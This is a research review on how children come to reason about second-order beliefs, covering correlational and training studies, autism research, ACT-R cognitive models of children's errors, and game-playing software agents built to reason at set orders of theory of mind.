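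Research on older children suggests a similarly modest connection. Osterhaus and Koerber (2020), in *Social cognition during and after kindergarten*, gave 229 children aged five to eight six first-order tasks and 18 advanced ones. Children who did better on the first-order tasks also did better at social reasoning, at noticing breaches of social norms and at dealing with ambiguity, even after the researchers controlled for language and self-control. Osterhaus, Koerber and Sodian (2016), in *Scaling of Advanced Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, studied larger samples of eight- to ten-year-olds and found that some children succeeded at several kinds of advanced task while others consistently failed. In another study by Osterhaus and Koerber, children improved sharply between six and seven and hardly at all from seven to ten. A new insight would produce a jump like that, but so could a gradual gain in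 memory, if children need a certain amount of memory to pass.

### Taking age out of a correlation

The children in the German study were within a few months of the same age at each session. In samples with a wider range, researchers can remove the effect of age with a partial correlation. If x is the first-order score, y the second-order score and z age, it is:

r(xy·z) = [r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)] / √[(1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²)]

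The top line subtracts the correlation that age alone would produce. The bottom line rescales the result, because removing the effect of age leaves less variation in the scores. This is the same as predicting each child's two scores from age, then checking whether children who score higher than predicted on one test also do so on the other.

In an invented example, the two tests have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with age. Age alone would produce a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 between the tests. Subtracting this from 0.5 leaves 0.14, and dividing by 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 gives a correlation of about 0.22 with age held constant. Among children of the same age, one test therefore accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other, compared with 25 per cent when age is ignored.

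The effect can be even larger in real data. Assuming a strict sequence, the correlation between the two levels for Huemer and colleagues' 129 children was about 0.30. The ages reported for the three groups imply correlations with age of about 0.63 for first-order success and 0.42 for second-order success. Controlling for age then leaves a partial correlation of only about 0.05. This correction is rough because it treats children as improving steadily with age, but it shows that a perfect sequence can leave almost no correlation once age is removed. Nearly all the youngest children fail the second level and nearly all the oldest pass the first, so at most ages one of the two scores varies little.

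Correcting for language or memory needs more care than correcting for age. Suppose children who understand first-order beliefs talk more about what people think, and this talk teaches them to follow second-order beliefs. Language would then be part of how the first level leads to the second, and correcting for it would hide a real connection.

### When nearly everyone passes or fails

If almost everyone passes a test (a ceiling effect) or almost everyone fails it (a floor effect), the results can completely hide its relation to another test. In *The Effect of Direct and Indirect Monitoring on Generosity Among Preschoolers*, Fujii, Takagishi and colleagues (2015) studied whether five-year-olds share more chocolate when someone is watching them. They also gave the children the Sally-Anne task, which 32 of 42 passed (76 per cent), and the ice-cream story, which 5 of 41 passed (12 per cent).

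Suppose that all five children who passed the ice-cream story also passed the Sally-Anne task. That would be perfect agreement with a strict sequence, but the correlation would be only about 0.2. If the two abilities had nothing to do with each other, about four of the five would have passed the Sally-Anne task anyway, simply because most children did. The whole case for a relation would rest on one child. In general, if a proportion p of children pass the easier test and a smaller proportion q pass the harder one, the highest possible correlation is:

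√[(q / (1 − q)) × ((1 − p) / p)]

It can reach 1 only if the two tests are equally hard, and first-order and second-order tasks almost never are.

*Desires and beliefs* has the same problem. It tested 59 Italian children, aged five to eight, on eight new second-order stories and two traditional ones. In the new stories, a character wanted either to get something or to avoid it, and the belief in question was either true or false.

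| | Belief is true | Belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants to get something** | 48% | 12% |
| **Wants to avoid something** | 8% | 2% |

In earlier research, children aged six to eleven had also found first-order questions harder when they involved false beliefs or the desire to avoid something. The same features may therefore cause difficulty at both levels. However, three of the four kinds of story were so hard that the scores are a poor measure of what children of this age can do. To get credit, a child also had to answer two control questions correctly, one about what the characters wanted, so some of the failures may be unrelated to second-order belief.

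None of the four kinds of story correlated significantly with the two traditional second-order tasks (correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22). All of these test second-order reasoning, so they should correlate with each other at least as strongly as first-order tests do with second-order tests. If floor effects can hide a relation between tests of the same level, a missing correlation between first-order and second-order tests is weak evidence that the two levels are unrelated.

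### Scoring that guarantees a sequence

For the traditional tasks, *Desires and beliefs* gave no credit for a second-order answer without a correct first-order one. Some researchers go further and ask the second-order question only if the child has passed the first level. Mizokawa (2018), in *Association Between Children's Theory of Mind and Responses to Insincere Praise*, told 72 Japanese children two first-order and two second-order stories. In the second-order stories, she asked the second-order question only if the child had correctly said what a character believed and how things really were. This saves time and spares children questions they will probably fail, and it suited Mizokawa's study, which only needed a measure of how mature each child's theory of mind was.

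Both practices build the sequence into the results, and they can also create a correlation out of nothing. Imagine 100 children, 80 of whom pass the first-order question, and suppose that everyone guesses the answer to the second-order question and has an even chance of being right. If the tester asks all of them, half of each group will pass, and the correlation will be zero. If the tester asks only the 80 and counts the other 20 as failures, the numbers are:

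| | Pass second-order | Fail second-order |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass first-order** | 40 | 40 |
| **Fail first-order** | 0 | 20 |

The correlation is now about 0.41, higher than any that Osterhaus and colleagues found across ages, even though the second-order answers are all guesses.

### What else goes with second-order success

If first-order scores only weakly predict who will pass at the second level, other factors may predict it better. Besides the links with language and executive function, Miller's review found links with several other aspects of children's development. Researchers have since tried to find out which parts of language and executive function matter.

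Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, may affect whether a child passes second-order tasks, because the child has to keep track of several beliefs at once. Research before 2017 gave conflicting results. Perner and colleagues found that children who could repeat longer strings of digits did better on second-order tasks, but Hasselhorn, Mahler and Grube found that a similar link disappeared once they controlled for age and vocabulary.

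In *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge (2017) gave 89 Turkish children two second-order stories and two memory tests. In the simple test, children repeated lists of words. In the complex one, they heard sentences such as "Bananas ride bicycles", said whether each was true, and recalled the last word of every sentence so far in reverse order. The researchers expected the complex test to better predict how children did on the stories, because the stories also require children to work through information step by step rather than just store it.

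| Study | Children | Memory test | Correlation with second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arslan and colleagues | 41, aged 4 to 6 | Judge sentences and recall their last words | 0.51 |
| Arslan and colleagues | 41, aged 4 to 6 | Repeat lists of words | 0.15 |
| Arslan and colleagues | 48, aged 6 to 8 | Judge sentences and recall their last words | 0.17 |
| *Desires and beliefs* | 59, aged 5 to 8 | Recall words in reverse order | 0.26 |
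| Paine and colleagues | 229, aged about 7 | Copy a sequence of circles on a screen | 0.09 |

The younger Turkish children's results matched what Arslan and colleagues expected, but only nine of the 41 scored above zero on the complex memory test, so the correlation of 0.51 depends heavily on those nine. The older children mostly answered the second-order questions correctly, so their scores varied too little for memory to predict much. The reasons they gave for their answers still varied a good deal, and when Arslan and colleagues scored those reasons, the correlation with complex memory rose to 0.37.

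Arslan and colleagues also tested grammar, because sentences can be nested in the same way as beliefs. Children had to find, for example, the picture of a sheep pushing a monkey that was pushing a sheep. In the younger group, grammar scores had a correlation of 0.33 with second-order scores, and correcting for age barely changed it. Correcting for complex memory reduced it to zero, because children who could follow the nested sentences also tended to do well on the memory test. Correcting for grammar lowered the correlation between memory and second-order scores only from 0.51 to 0.41. Memory therefore looks more important than grammar, though the grammar test was less demanding than a second-order story because the children could look at the pictures while working out the sentences.

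In *Late, but not early, arriving younger siblings foster firstborns' understanding*, Paine, Pearce and colleagues (2018) found no link between second-order performance and either working memory or self-control in a large sample of Welsh firstborns. Their memory test was visual, while second-order tasks are stories children listen to, which may explain why memory showed no link. Children with larger vocabularies did do better on the second-order tasks.

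Paine and colleagues were mainly interested in siblings. They acted out a story with toy figures in which a child secretly watches a younger sibling hide the child's teddy. Thirty-four per cent of the children with a younger sibling answered the second-order question correctly, justified their answer and passed some further checks, compared with 18 per cent of those without one. Among children with a younger sibling, 25 per cent passed if the age gap was about two years or less, and 37 per cent if it was longer. The researchers did not test first-order belief at the same visit, so the children with younger siblings may have been ahead at both levels. The two groups were similar in age, vocabulary and social background, but families who have a second child may differ in ways the researchers did not measure.

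Children who pass the second level are also more likely to understand that what people believe about an object depends on how they would describe it. Huemer and colleagues showed children a rubber die that was also an eraser. A puppet who did not know this watched the experimenter put the die in one box and an ordinary eraser in another. The children were asked where the puppet would look for an eraser. Most knew that the puppet did not realise the die was an eraser. Even so, those who had passed only the first level chose the right box 47 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Those who had passed both levels chose it at least 75 per cent of the time, and age and verbal ability did not fully explain their advantage.

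The children who had passed only the first level did much better, with at least 73 per cent correct, if Heinz heard where the die was but never saw it, or if he saw it before the children learned it was also an eraser. They could therefore predict what Heinz would do. According to Huemer and colleagues, the children wrongly assumed that anyone who sees an object can think of it in all the ways they do. To avoid this mistake, a child has to consider how the object looks from Heinz's point of view, which Huemer and colleagues regard as a second-order problem.

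Something similar seems to apply to children's knowledge of their own minds. In *Knowing minds*, Kloo, Sodian and colleagues (2020) showed two toys to 67 children aged five years and nine months, hid one toy in a box and asked the children whether they knew which one was inside. In earlier studies, most children up to the age of five said they did. In the 2020 study, children who had done better on theory-of-mind tests when they were younger were more likely to admit they did not know, even after the researchers corrected for verbal intelligence and self-control. To give that answer, a child has to see that either of two possibilities they have in mind could be true, which involves thinking about a thought, as second-order tasks do.

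### Autistic people who pass the first level

People who can follow first-order beliefs may not soon learn to follow second-order ones. Autistic people are a good test of this because many pass first-order tasks late or not at all. Baron-Cohen (1989), in *The autistic child's theory of mind*, studied the 20 per cent of autistic children who had passed a first-order task in earlier research. He gave ten of them the ice-cream story, and none answered the second-order question correctly. They did far worse than children with Down's syndrome and children with no disability.

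This result would make sense if, as Frith and colleagues suspected, autistic children who pass the Sally-Anne task have only learned that people who miss a change do not know about it. That rule gives the wrong answer in the ice-cream story when applied to Mary, because she found out that the van moved. Baron-Cohen suggested instead that autism involves a specific delay in developing a theory of mind. In either case, he could not have predicted who would pass the second level from who passed the first.

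Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan report that later results were mixed. Ozonoff, Pennington and Rogers found in 1991 that autistic people with relatively high general ability did worse than a comparison group on second-order tasks. But Ozonoff's group found no such difference in people with Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis then given to some people who would now be called autistic. Bowler got the same result in 1992, although his participants with Asperger syndrome were less likely to mention what the characters thought or knew when they explained their answers. Ozonoff's participants with Asperger syndrome had better verbal memory than the autistic participants, so they may have found it easier to remember a long story, regardless of how well they understood beliefs.

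Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan investigated this with shorter stories. They tested 12 autistic people aged 8 to 22 and 12 non-autistic people with intellectual disabilities, all of whom had already passed a first-order task. The groups had similar IQs, vocabularies and understanding of complex sentences. Participants heard the puppy story and another in which a boy misleads his sister about where he has put a chocolate bar. Seven of the 12 autistic participants and eight of the 12 controls answered the second-order belief question correctly for both stories. The paper's average scores fit six and seven better, but the groups hardly differ either way. Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan concluded that for all children who have passed the first level, success at the second depends more on how well they process information than on any new concept.

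The figures are very uncertain because so few people were tested. Seven out of 12 is compatible with a true pass rate between about 28 and 85 per cent, and none out of ten with any rate up to about 31 per cent. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between Baron-Cohen's result and this one. The shorter stories probably helped, but the studies tested different people, so the participants' age and language may have mattered too. To isolate the effect of the story, someone would have to give both versions to the same people.

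The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence. If eight controls passed, a standard exact test would have found a significant difference only if two or fewer autistic participants had passed, so the study could have missed a substantial difference. Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan also point out that matching the groups on language may have removed a difference. They found no significant correlation between language and second-order scores within either group, but 12 people are too few to rule one out.

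Even with the shorter stories, at least a third of each group failed. The autistic participants had an average age of 17 and the vocabulary of a typical nine-year-old, yet Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan describe their second-order performance as comparable to that of typical four- and five-year-olds. Losing track of the story may explain some failures, since two autistic participants and three controls could not say in either story whether the deceived character knew the truth. But for most of the others, passing a first-order task, perhaps years earlier, was not enough to predict whether they would pass a simple second-order one.

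## Training children and modelling their mistakes

Many people who pass a first-order task fail a second-order one, and their wrong answers could help explain why. But in stories like those about the coin and the ice-cream van, a child who reports the facts gives the same wrong answer as a child who works out only one person's belief.

### A story with three hiding places

Burcu Arslan, Niels Taatgen and Rineke Verbrugge illustrate the problem in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* with a story about a boy called Murat, who won't share his chocolate with his sister, Ayla. He puts it in a drawer and leaves the room. Ayla is upset and moves it to the toy box. Murat sees her through the window, but she does not see him. The standard story ends here, and the experimenter asks where Ayla thinks Murat will look for the chocolate. The right answer is the drawer.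 A child who says "the toy box" could be reporting either where the chocolate is or where Murat thinks it is.

In a longer version, both children then leave, and their mother finds the chocolate while cleaning. She moves it to the TV stand without telling either of them, so the question at each order now has a different answer.

| Order | What the child works out | Standard story | Longer story |
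|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Where the chocolate is | Toy box | TV stand |
| First | Where Murat will look | Toy box | Toy box |
| Second | Where Ayla thinks Murat will look | Drawer | Drawer |

The third location makes wrong answers easier to interpret, but not right ones, because a child who simply thinks that people look for things where they left them will also give the right answer, "the drawer".

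### Two ways of learning from "wrong"

Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge built two computer models of a child who answers this question repeatedly and is told only whether each answer was right. Both models run on ACT-R, a general program for simulating human thought that combines a memory for facts with a set of if-then rules. Hiatt and Trafton had earlier modelled the same development by raising two settings, one of which represented brain maturation. Arslan and the others wanted their models to develop through learning alone.

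Each model starts with the story in memory as a series of facts in order of time, and can use them in three ways:

- **Zero-order:** take the latest fact about the chocolate, which gives the TV stand.
- **First-order:** check whether Murat saw the chocolate there. He did not, so go back to the last place he saw it, the toy box.
- **Second-order:** do the same, then check whether Ayla saw Murat watching her. She did not, so go back to where Murat put the chocolate, the drawer.

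The first model stores these strategies as memories and uses whichever is most active. A memory's activation depends on how often the model has used it and how long ago it formed:

B_i = ln[n / (1 − d)] − d × ln(L)

B_i is the activation of memory i, n is the number of times the model has stored or used it, L is the time since it formed, d is the rate of decay and ln is the natural logarithm. With d at 0.5, the usual value in ACT-R, doubling the number of uses raises activation by 0.69, and quadrupling the memory's age without further use lowers it by the same amount. The model adds random noise to activation, so it does not always retrieve the memory with the highest B_i.

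This model begins with only the zero-order strategy, at a high activation of 6, because young children have had years of practice at reporting how things are. It then moves up one order at a time:

1. The model answers "the TV stand" and receives the feedback "wrong".
2. It responds by storing a strategy one order higher, which answers from Murat's point of view. The zero-order memory is still stronger, so the next few answers are the same, but each "wrong" adds to the first-order memory.
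3. At about the tenth attempt, the first-order memory becomes the stronger one and the model starts to answer "the toy box". This is also wrong, so the model begins storing the second-order strategy, which considers Murat's reasoning from Ayla's point of view.
4. At about the 26th attempt, the second-order memory takes the lead. The model answers "the drawer", and the feedback "correct" strengthens that strategy until the others no longer compete with it.

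The second model has all three strategies from the start, as if-then rules. Each rule has a utility, a running estimate of how well it pays, and the model uses the rule with the highest one. After each use the utility changes as follows:

U_i(n) = U_i(n − 1) + α × [R_i(n) − U_i(n − 1)]

U_i(n) is the utility of rule i after its nth use, U_i(n − 1) is its utility before that use, R_i(n) is the reward it receives for that use and α is the learning rate. The reward is 0 for a wrong answer and 20 for a right one, minus a small amount for the time between using the rule and getting the reward. The zero-order strategy starts with a utility of 100, the first-order strategy with 25 and the second-order strategy with 5.

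With ACT-R's usual learning rate of 0.2, and ignoring noise and the deduction for time, a strategy loses a fifth of its utility with every wrong answer. The zero-order strategy therefore drops from 100 to 80, then 64, and falls below 25 after seven mistakes. It and the first-order strategy then decline together, because the model uses whichever has the higher utility, and that strategy gets no reward and falls below the other. The model tries the second-order strategy only when both are down to about 5. That strategy receives a reward of 20 and soon takes over.

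The researchers ran each model 10,000 times, as 100 simulated children answering the question 100 times each.

| Attempt | Memory model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 to 12 | 60% first-order, 40% zero-order | Zero-order and first-order equally often |
| About 26 to 30 | Half first-order, half second-order | 60% second-order, the rest a mixture |
| About 50 | All second-order | All second-order |

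The memory model and the reward model both end up with the right answer, but only the memory model goes through a stage in which nearly all its mistakes are first-order.

### What five-year-olds get wrong

To see which pattern children follow, the researchers tested 79 Dutch five- and six-year-olds on two second-order stories. One had three locations, and the other was like the bake-sale story, which also has three possible answers. They left out seven children who got both right because they wanted to study mistakes.

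| Answer | Three locations | Bake-sale type |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order (correct) | 17% | 17% |
| First-order | 51% | 57% |
| Zero-order | 28% | 19% |

The other children said they did not know. Of all the answers, 17 per cent were correct, or about 25 per cent if the seven excluded children are included. Of the wrong answers, 65 per cent were first-order and 29 per cent zero-order. Children who were guessing would have given the two wrong answers about equally often, so most of these children were reasoning about a belief when they failed. They could do so accurately, since they answered 81 per cent of the first-order questions correctly in one kind of story and 93 per cent in the other.

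The result counts against the reward model, at least with these starting values. It supports the memory model less strongly, because that model predicted no zero-order answers from children with enough first-order practice. The researchers attribute the 29 per cent to distraction or limited working memory, and show that changing the amount of noise changes the predicted percentages. The memory model also passes through every mixture of zero-order and first-order answers as it learns, so at some point it would match almost any result. At about the 12th attempt, its mixture is already close to the children's.

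The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. The experimenter asked where Murat would look immediately before asking where Ayla thought he would look, so a confused child could have repeated the previous answer. The researchers doubt this, because other children had given mostly zero-order answers to a similar test. But that result shows only that an earlier question does not always determine the answer, and children may differ in how they respond to it.

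The two earlier studies that could distinguish these mistakes had conflicting results. Hollebrandse and colleagues published one in 2008, and *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors* cites preliminary results from the other, which was conducted in low-income preschools.

| Children | Second-order | First-order | Zero-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 Americans, aged about 7 | 58% | 32% | 0% |
| Aged 5 to 6, at low-income preschools | At most about 20% | About 20% | 60% |
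| 72 Dutch children, aged 5 to 6 | 17% | 54% | 24% |

The American children were older, which may explain why none of them just reported the facts, but age cannot explain the difference between the other two groups. Arslan and colleagues point out that their sample came from a mostly upper-middle-class school whose pupils scored near the top on national tests. If the memory model is right, the children at the low-income preschools may have had less practice at first-order reasoning and so been at an earlier stage of the same development. This is plausible, but nobody measured how much practice either group had.

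Both models also assume much of what the conceptual-change and complexity hypotheses disagree about. They have perfect memory for the story and make no errors in carrying out the second-order strategy once they select it. The memory model can always build a higher strategy by attributing its current one to someone else, which a child could do only after realising that beliefs can be about beliefs. The models therefore describe how a child already capable of second-order reasoning might come to use it, but they cannot explain where that capability comes from. The researchers acknowledge that they assume five-year-olds have the necessary skills.

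### Twelve stories in two days

Both models learn from being told only that an answer is wrong, but earlier research gave little reason to expect this of children. In 2000, Clements, Rustin and McCallum trained 91 three- to five-year-olds on first-order stories. Children who heard detailed explanations improved, but those who heard only whether they were right did not. In 2003, Melot and Angeard found that four- and five-year-olds also did not improve when they practised first-order stories without feedback.

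Arslan (2017), in *A computational cognitive modeling approach*, a doctoral thesis, reports what happened when 106 children, most of them five years old, practised second-order stories instead. (The answers from the 72 children came from the first session of this larger project.) At that session each child heard three stories: one like the birthday puppy, one like the bake sale and one with three locations. Nine children who got all three right took no further part. On each of two training days, the others heard six more second-order stories, three like the puppy and three like the bake sale, and had to explain their answers. The experimenter treated three groups differently:

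- **Explanation:** the child heard whether the answer was right, what the right answer was and why. For example, the experimenter might say that the boy saw the puppy but his mother did not see him, so she still thinks he expects a basketball.
- **Answer only:** the child heard whether the answer was right and what the right answer was.
- **No feedback:** the child heard nothing about the answer.

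A control group spent the two days on stories from a Dutch children's book, with questions unrelated to anyone's thoughts. All four groups then heard three new second-order stories without feedback, and three more roughly four months after the first session.

| Group | Children | Correct before | Correct after | Correct at four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 23 | 31% | 68% | 73% |
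| Answer only | 23 | 25% | 49% | 56% |
| No feedback | 26 | 33% | 55% | 68% |
| Control | 34 | 29% | 35% | 46% |

After allowing for age, verbal ability and working memory, the two feedback groups improved significantly more than the control group. The no-feedback group's advantage just missed significance (p = 0.09, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). The journal version, *Accelerating the Development of Second‐Order False Belief Reasoning* (Arslan, Verbrugge and colleagues, 2018), reports significant gains in all three trained groups and describes the effect as stable at four months. The trained groups' scores did last, but the control group had also improved by then. In the thesis, only the explanation group's gains were still significantly larger than the control group's.

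The groups were small and not perfectly matched. *Teaching Children to Attribute Second-order False Beliefs* (Arslan, Verbrugge and colleagues, 2015), an earlier conference paper, includes only the two feedback groups, who were on average about four months older than the no-feedback group and five months older than the control group. Correcting for this statistically helps, but starting with similar groups is better. The results also do not show which kind of feedback works best. The explanation group gained most, as the memory model predicted, but its lead over the answer-only group could be due to chance. *The promotion of mature theory of mind skills in educational settings*, a review of such programmes, concludes that the type of feedback was not crucial.

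The researchers left three-location stories out of the training to test whether the learning would carry over to them, and it did. The three trained groups together improved by 29 percentage points on these stories and by 27 on the kinds they had practised, compared with 8 and 4 points in the control group. The answer-only group seemed to transfer less than the others, though the difference was not significant. Scores on three-location stories rose further in the following months, but they also rose in the control group, so training probably did not cause the later rise.

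The improvement without feedback was a surprise, and neither model explains it. Both change strategy only in response to feedback, so a simulated child who received none would keep making the same mistake. Arslan suggests that having to explain their answers made the children think again. The questions the experimenter asked before the second-order question, such as "Does Ayla know that Murat saw her?", may also have helped, because they drew attention to the fact that a child needs. If the child got one of these wrong, the experimenter repeated that part of the story and asked again.

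Children may have learned second-order reasoning without explanations because of how they were taught, rather than because it is easier to teach than first-order reasoning. Clements and colleagues gave each child only two first-order training stories, compared with twelve here, and did not give the right answer after saying "wrong".

### Why the children improved so quickly

Arslan and colleagues attribute five-year-olds' failures to a lack of experience. On this view, children can already work out what Ayla thinks Murat thinks, but they rarely need to in everyday life, so they fall back on the first-order reasoning they use most. A few training sessions would be enough to change this habit, and children who changed it should also do better on a new kind of story.

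The children might instead have learned a pattern in the answers. In every training story, one character secretly finds something out, and the right answer is what the other character still thinks the first one believes. To check for simple tricks, the researchers included stories in which nothing is secret. In one, the boy finds the puppy while his mother is in the room, so she knows he expects a puppy. Children answered 92 per cent of these questions correctly. Those who had learned to avoid what is actually true, or always to pick what the boy heard from his mother, would have got them wrong.

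This check is less demanding than it looks, because zero-order and first-order reasoning also give the right answer when nothing is secret. A child could also pass it with a cleverer rule, naming whatever the two characters last saw or talked about together. This rule gives "the basketball" if the boy is alone when he finds the puppy, "the puppy" if his mother is with him, and "the drawer" in the chocolate story, so it would transfer to the untrained stories. It would fail in a story where Ayla's mother tells her, wrongly, that Murat thinks the chocolate is in the fridge. Ayla would then think that Murat thinks it is there, but a child using the rule would still say "the drawer".

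Some of the improvement may also have come from children abandoning a wrong answer without finding a better method. A child who guessed would get half of the puppy stories and a third of the others right, or 39 per cent overall, which is more than any group scored at the start. The answer-only group finished at 49 per cent, not far above the guessing rate.

The reasons the children gave are the best evidence that they learned more than this. To get credit, a child had to mention what one character knew or did not know about what the other had seen or heard. Half of the children in the no-feedback group gave better reasons after training than before, compared with about a quarter of the control group. Children who had heard explanations could have been repeating them, but the no-feedback group had heard none.

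The children's memory cannot have grown much in the week or so between the tests, so their quick gains count against the idea that five-year-olds must wait for their memory to grow. The complexity hypothesis could still be right. By the twelfth story with the same structure, a child knows which facts will matter and has less to keep in mind, so practice could make the task simpler without changing the child's memory or habits. A conceptual change is also possible, because a child who is close to realising that beliefs can be about beliefs might need only a few good examples.

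One way to separate these explanations is to train the suspected causes. Polyanskaya, Eigsti and colleagues (2021), in *Second‑Order False Beliefs and Linguistic Recursion in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, randomly assigned autistic children to practise nested sentences, practise working memory, or just spend time with the experimenter. Compared with the last group, children who practised nested sentences improved on second-order stories by 0.21 standard deviations, and those who practised memory improved by 0.74. The complexity hypothesis predicts a gain from memory practice, which a missing habit would not explain. But Polyanskaya and colleagues suggest that some autistic children solve these stories by using language and general reasoning to make up for a weaker intuitive grasp of other minds, so the result may not apply to the Dutch five-year-olds.

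A mixture of habit and complexity fits the Dutch results best. The children could already reason about one belief, and roughly an hour of practice helped many of them to reason about two, but even the most successful group still got almost a third of the answers wrong. Experience outside the laboratory may also matter. *Literacy predicts performance on a second-order false-belief task* reports a link between literacy and performance on the chocolate and puppy stories, though this link cannot show that learning to read causes better performance.

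None of these experiments tested whether first-order training improves second-order performance. Every story that the Dutch children practised included both a first-order and a second-order question, and the control group practised neither. To separate the effects of the two kinds of question, another group would have to hear the same number of stories and answer only first-order questions. That group would probably have gained little from more first-order practice, because the children in the study were already getting 95 per cent of those questions right.

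## Artificial agents built to reason at a chosen order

Psychologists have to infer what order of theory of mind a child used to answer a question about Ayla and Murat. The designers of an artificial agent can set the order in advance and measure what each additional order adds.

### Players that model their opponents

Verbrugge (2013), in *Logic in the Lab*, defines reasoning at order k + 1 as modelling someone's reasoning at order k. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, turned this definition into programs that play games against each other. Their zero-order agent predicts an opponent's next move from the opponent's past moves. The first-order agent works out what a zero-order agent would do in the opponent's place, and the second-order agent works out what a first-order agent would do. This numbering does not count the thinker's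 own mental state, so it matches the numbering in this report.

Suppose that two of these programs, Ada and Ben, play rock-paper-scissors repeatedly. What Ada "believes" is stored as lists of probabilities:

- **b0:** how likely Ben is to play each move.
- **b1:** how likely Ben thinks Ada is to play each move.
- **b2:** how likely Ben thinks Ada thinks he is to play each move.

A zero-order Ada has only b0, a first-order Ada also has b1, and a second-order Ada has all three. At every order, she picks the move with the highest expected score, counting a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. To predict Ben, she makes the same calculation from his side. She then combines this prediction with what she already expected:

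new probability of a move = (1 − c) × old probability, plus c if it is the predicted move

Here c is her confidence in that order of reasoning, from 0 to 1. In a made-up round, each list gives paper a probability of 0.6 and the other two moves 0.2 each, and c is 0.8 at both orders.

1. **Zero-order:** Ben will probably play paper, so Ada plays scissors.
2. **First-order:** Ben expects paper from Ada, so he will play scissors. Ada plays rock.
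3. **Second-order:** Ben thinks Ada expects paper from him and will therefore play scissors, so he will play rock. Ada plays paper.

| Ada's order | Chance of rock from Ben | Chance of paper | Chance of scissors | Ada plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Scissors |
| First | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.84 | Rock |
| Second | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.17 | Paper |

For the third row, Ada also has to assume a value for Ben's confidence in his first-order reasoning. De Weerd and colleagues set this at 0.8 and found that any value above 0.5 gave much the same results.

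Ada does not know Ben's order, so after each round she adjusts her confidence at each order k:

- If the prediction was wrong, c_k becomes (1 − λ) × c_k.
- If it was right and every lower-order prediction was wrong, c_k becomes λ + (1 − λ) × c_k.
- If it was right but a lower-order prediction was right too, c_k stays the same.

The learning speed λ also runs from 0 to 1. Suppose it is 0.5 and Ben plays rock. Ada's first-order prediction was wrong, so her confidence in first-order reasoning falls from 0.8 to 0.4, while her confidence in second-order reasoning rises to 0.9. If Ben plays scissors instead, her first-order confidence rises to 0.9 and her second-order confidence falls to 0.4. In that round, a second-order Ada plays paper and loses, while a first-order Ada would have played rock and won. An agent benefits from reasoning further than its opponent only if the opponent reasons as far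 as the agent assumes.

Ada also shifts b0 and b2 towards the move Ben made, and b1 towards her own. Because both players see every move, b2 gradually comes to resemble b0. Second-order reasoning in this game therefore involves two minds, but neither player has missed an event, unlike Ayla, who didn't see Murat watching her through the window.

### Where the gains level off

De Weerd and colleagues had each agent play an opponent one order lower, in 500 series of 20 games. The first-order agent beat the zero-order agent at almost any learning speed, and the second-order agent did nearly as well against the first-order agent. The third-order agent had only a small advantage over the second-order agent. When the fourth-order agent played the third-order agent, the faster learner tended to win.

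The third-order agent's advantage in rock-paper-scissors may be small because the game has only three moves, so a fourth prediction must repeat one of the others. But it was also small in a version with five moves, and even smaller in Limited Bidding, where each player has five numbered tokens and uses one per round, and the higher number wins.

De Weerd and colleagues instead attribute the limit to the opponent's behaviour. When the third-order agent starts to play like a second-order one, all of its second-order opponent's predictions fail. The opponent loses confidence in them and returns to zero-order play. When the third-order agent tries to exploit this, the opponent's predictions start working again and it changes strategy once more. These changes make the opponent hard to predict.

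The gains also depend on opponents always choosing what looks like their best move. No order of reasoning can beat a player who chooses at random. In a game where two moves beat each move, the opponent's best reply was less obvious and the advantage of higher-order reasoning shrank. In plain rock-paper-scissors, remembering more of the opponent's past moves seemed to help more than modelling their mind.

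Negotiation differs from these games because both sides can gain. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015), in *Negotiating with other minds*, used Colored Trails, a game in which players cross a board of coloured tiles by handing in chips of matching colours. Each player has a goal tile that the other does not know, and they take turns proposing chip swaps until one accepts or withdraws.

Zero-order agents could negotiate well, but each did better by changing its offers more slowly. If neither changed its offers at all, they never reached a deal. A first-order agent prevented this by considering what its partner wanted, but the zero-order partner got the larger share. A second-order agent usually got more than a first-order partner. It sometimes made an offer it expected its partner to reject, to influence the partner's next offer. Second-order reasoning worked no better than first-order reasoning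 against a zero-order partner, which has no model of what others want.

How much first-order reasoning helps an agent also depends on whether its environment changes. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022), two agents compete to trade with a third, and each makes a single offer. Against a zero-order competitor on a board that never changed, a zero-order agent gained 14.8 points from trading and a first-order agent gained 16.8. When every game had a new board, the zero-order agent gained nothing and the first-order agent gained 22.0. The zero-order agent had no earlier games on the same board to learn from, so it asked for all the chips and the third agent refused.

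| Setting | First-order against zero-order | Second against first | Third against second | Fourth against third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | Clear advantage | Clear advantage | Small advantage | None |
| Limited Bidding | Clear advantage | Clear advantage | Marginal | None |
| Taking turns to make offers | Avoids breakdown, but gets the smaller share | Usually gets the larger share | – | – |
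| One offer each | 2 to 22 points better | Some further gain | Some further gain | None |

(The last row compares how much agents of different orders gained, rather than matching them directly against each other.)

People may adjust their order of reasoning to their partner. In the 2015 paper, 27 students each played eight negotiations against agents of each order from zero to two, without knowing that the agents differed in order. A third-order agent then compared the students' offers with those that agents of each order would have made. The students' offers were more like a second-order agent's when their partner was second-order. But second-order agents opened with less generous offers, so the students may have bargained harder in response without reasoning any further about their partner's mind.

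In *Theory of mind in the Mod game*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij compared simulated agents with people playing a larger version of rock-paper-scissors. Players choose a number from 1 to 24 and score a point for everyone who chose the number just below, with 1 beating 24. From one round to the next, people most often kept their number or raised it by up to four. Zero-order agents typically went up by one, second-order agents by up to three and third-order agents by up to four. People's choices were closer to those of the higher-order agents but varied more than any agent's.

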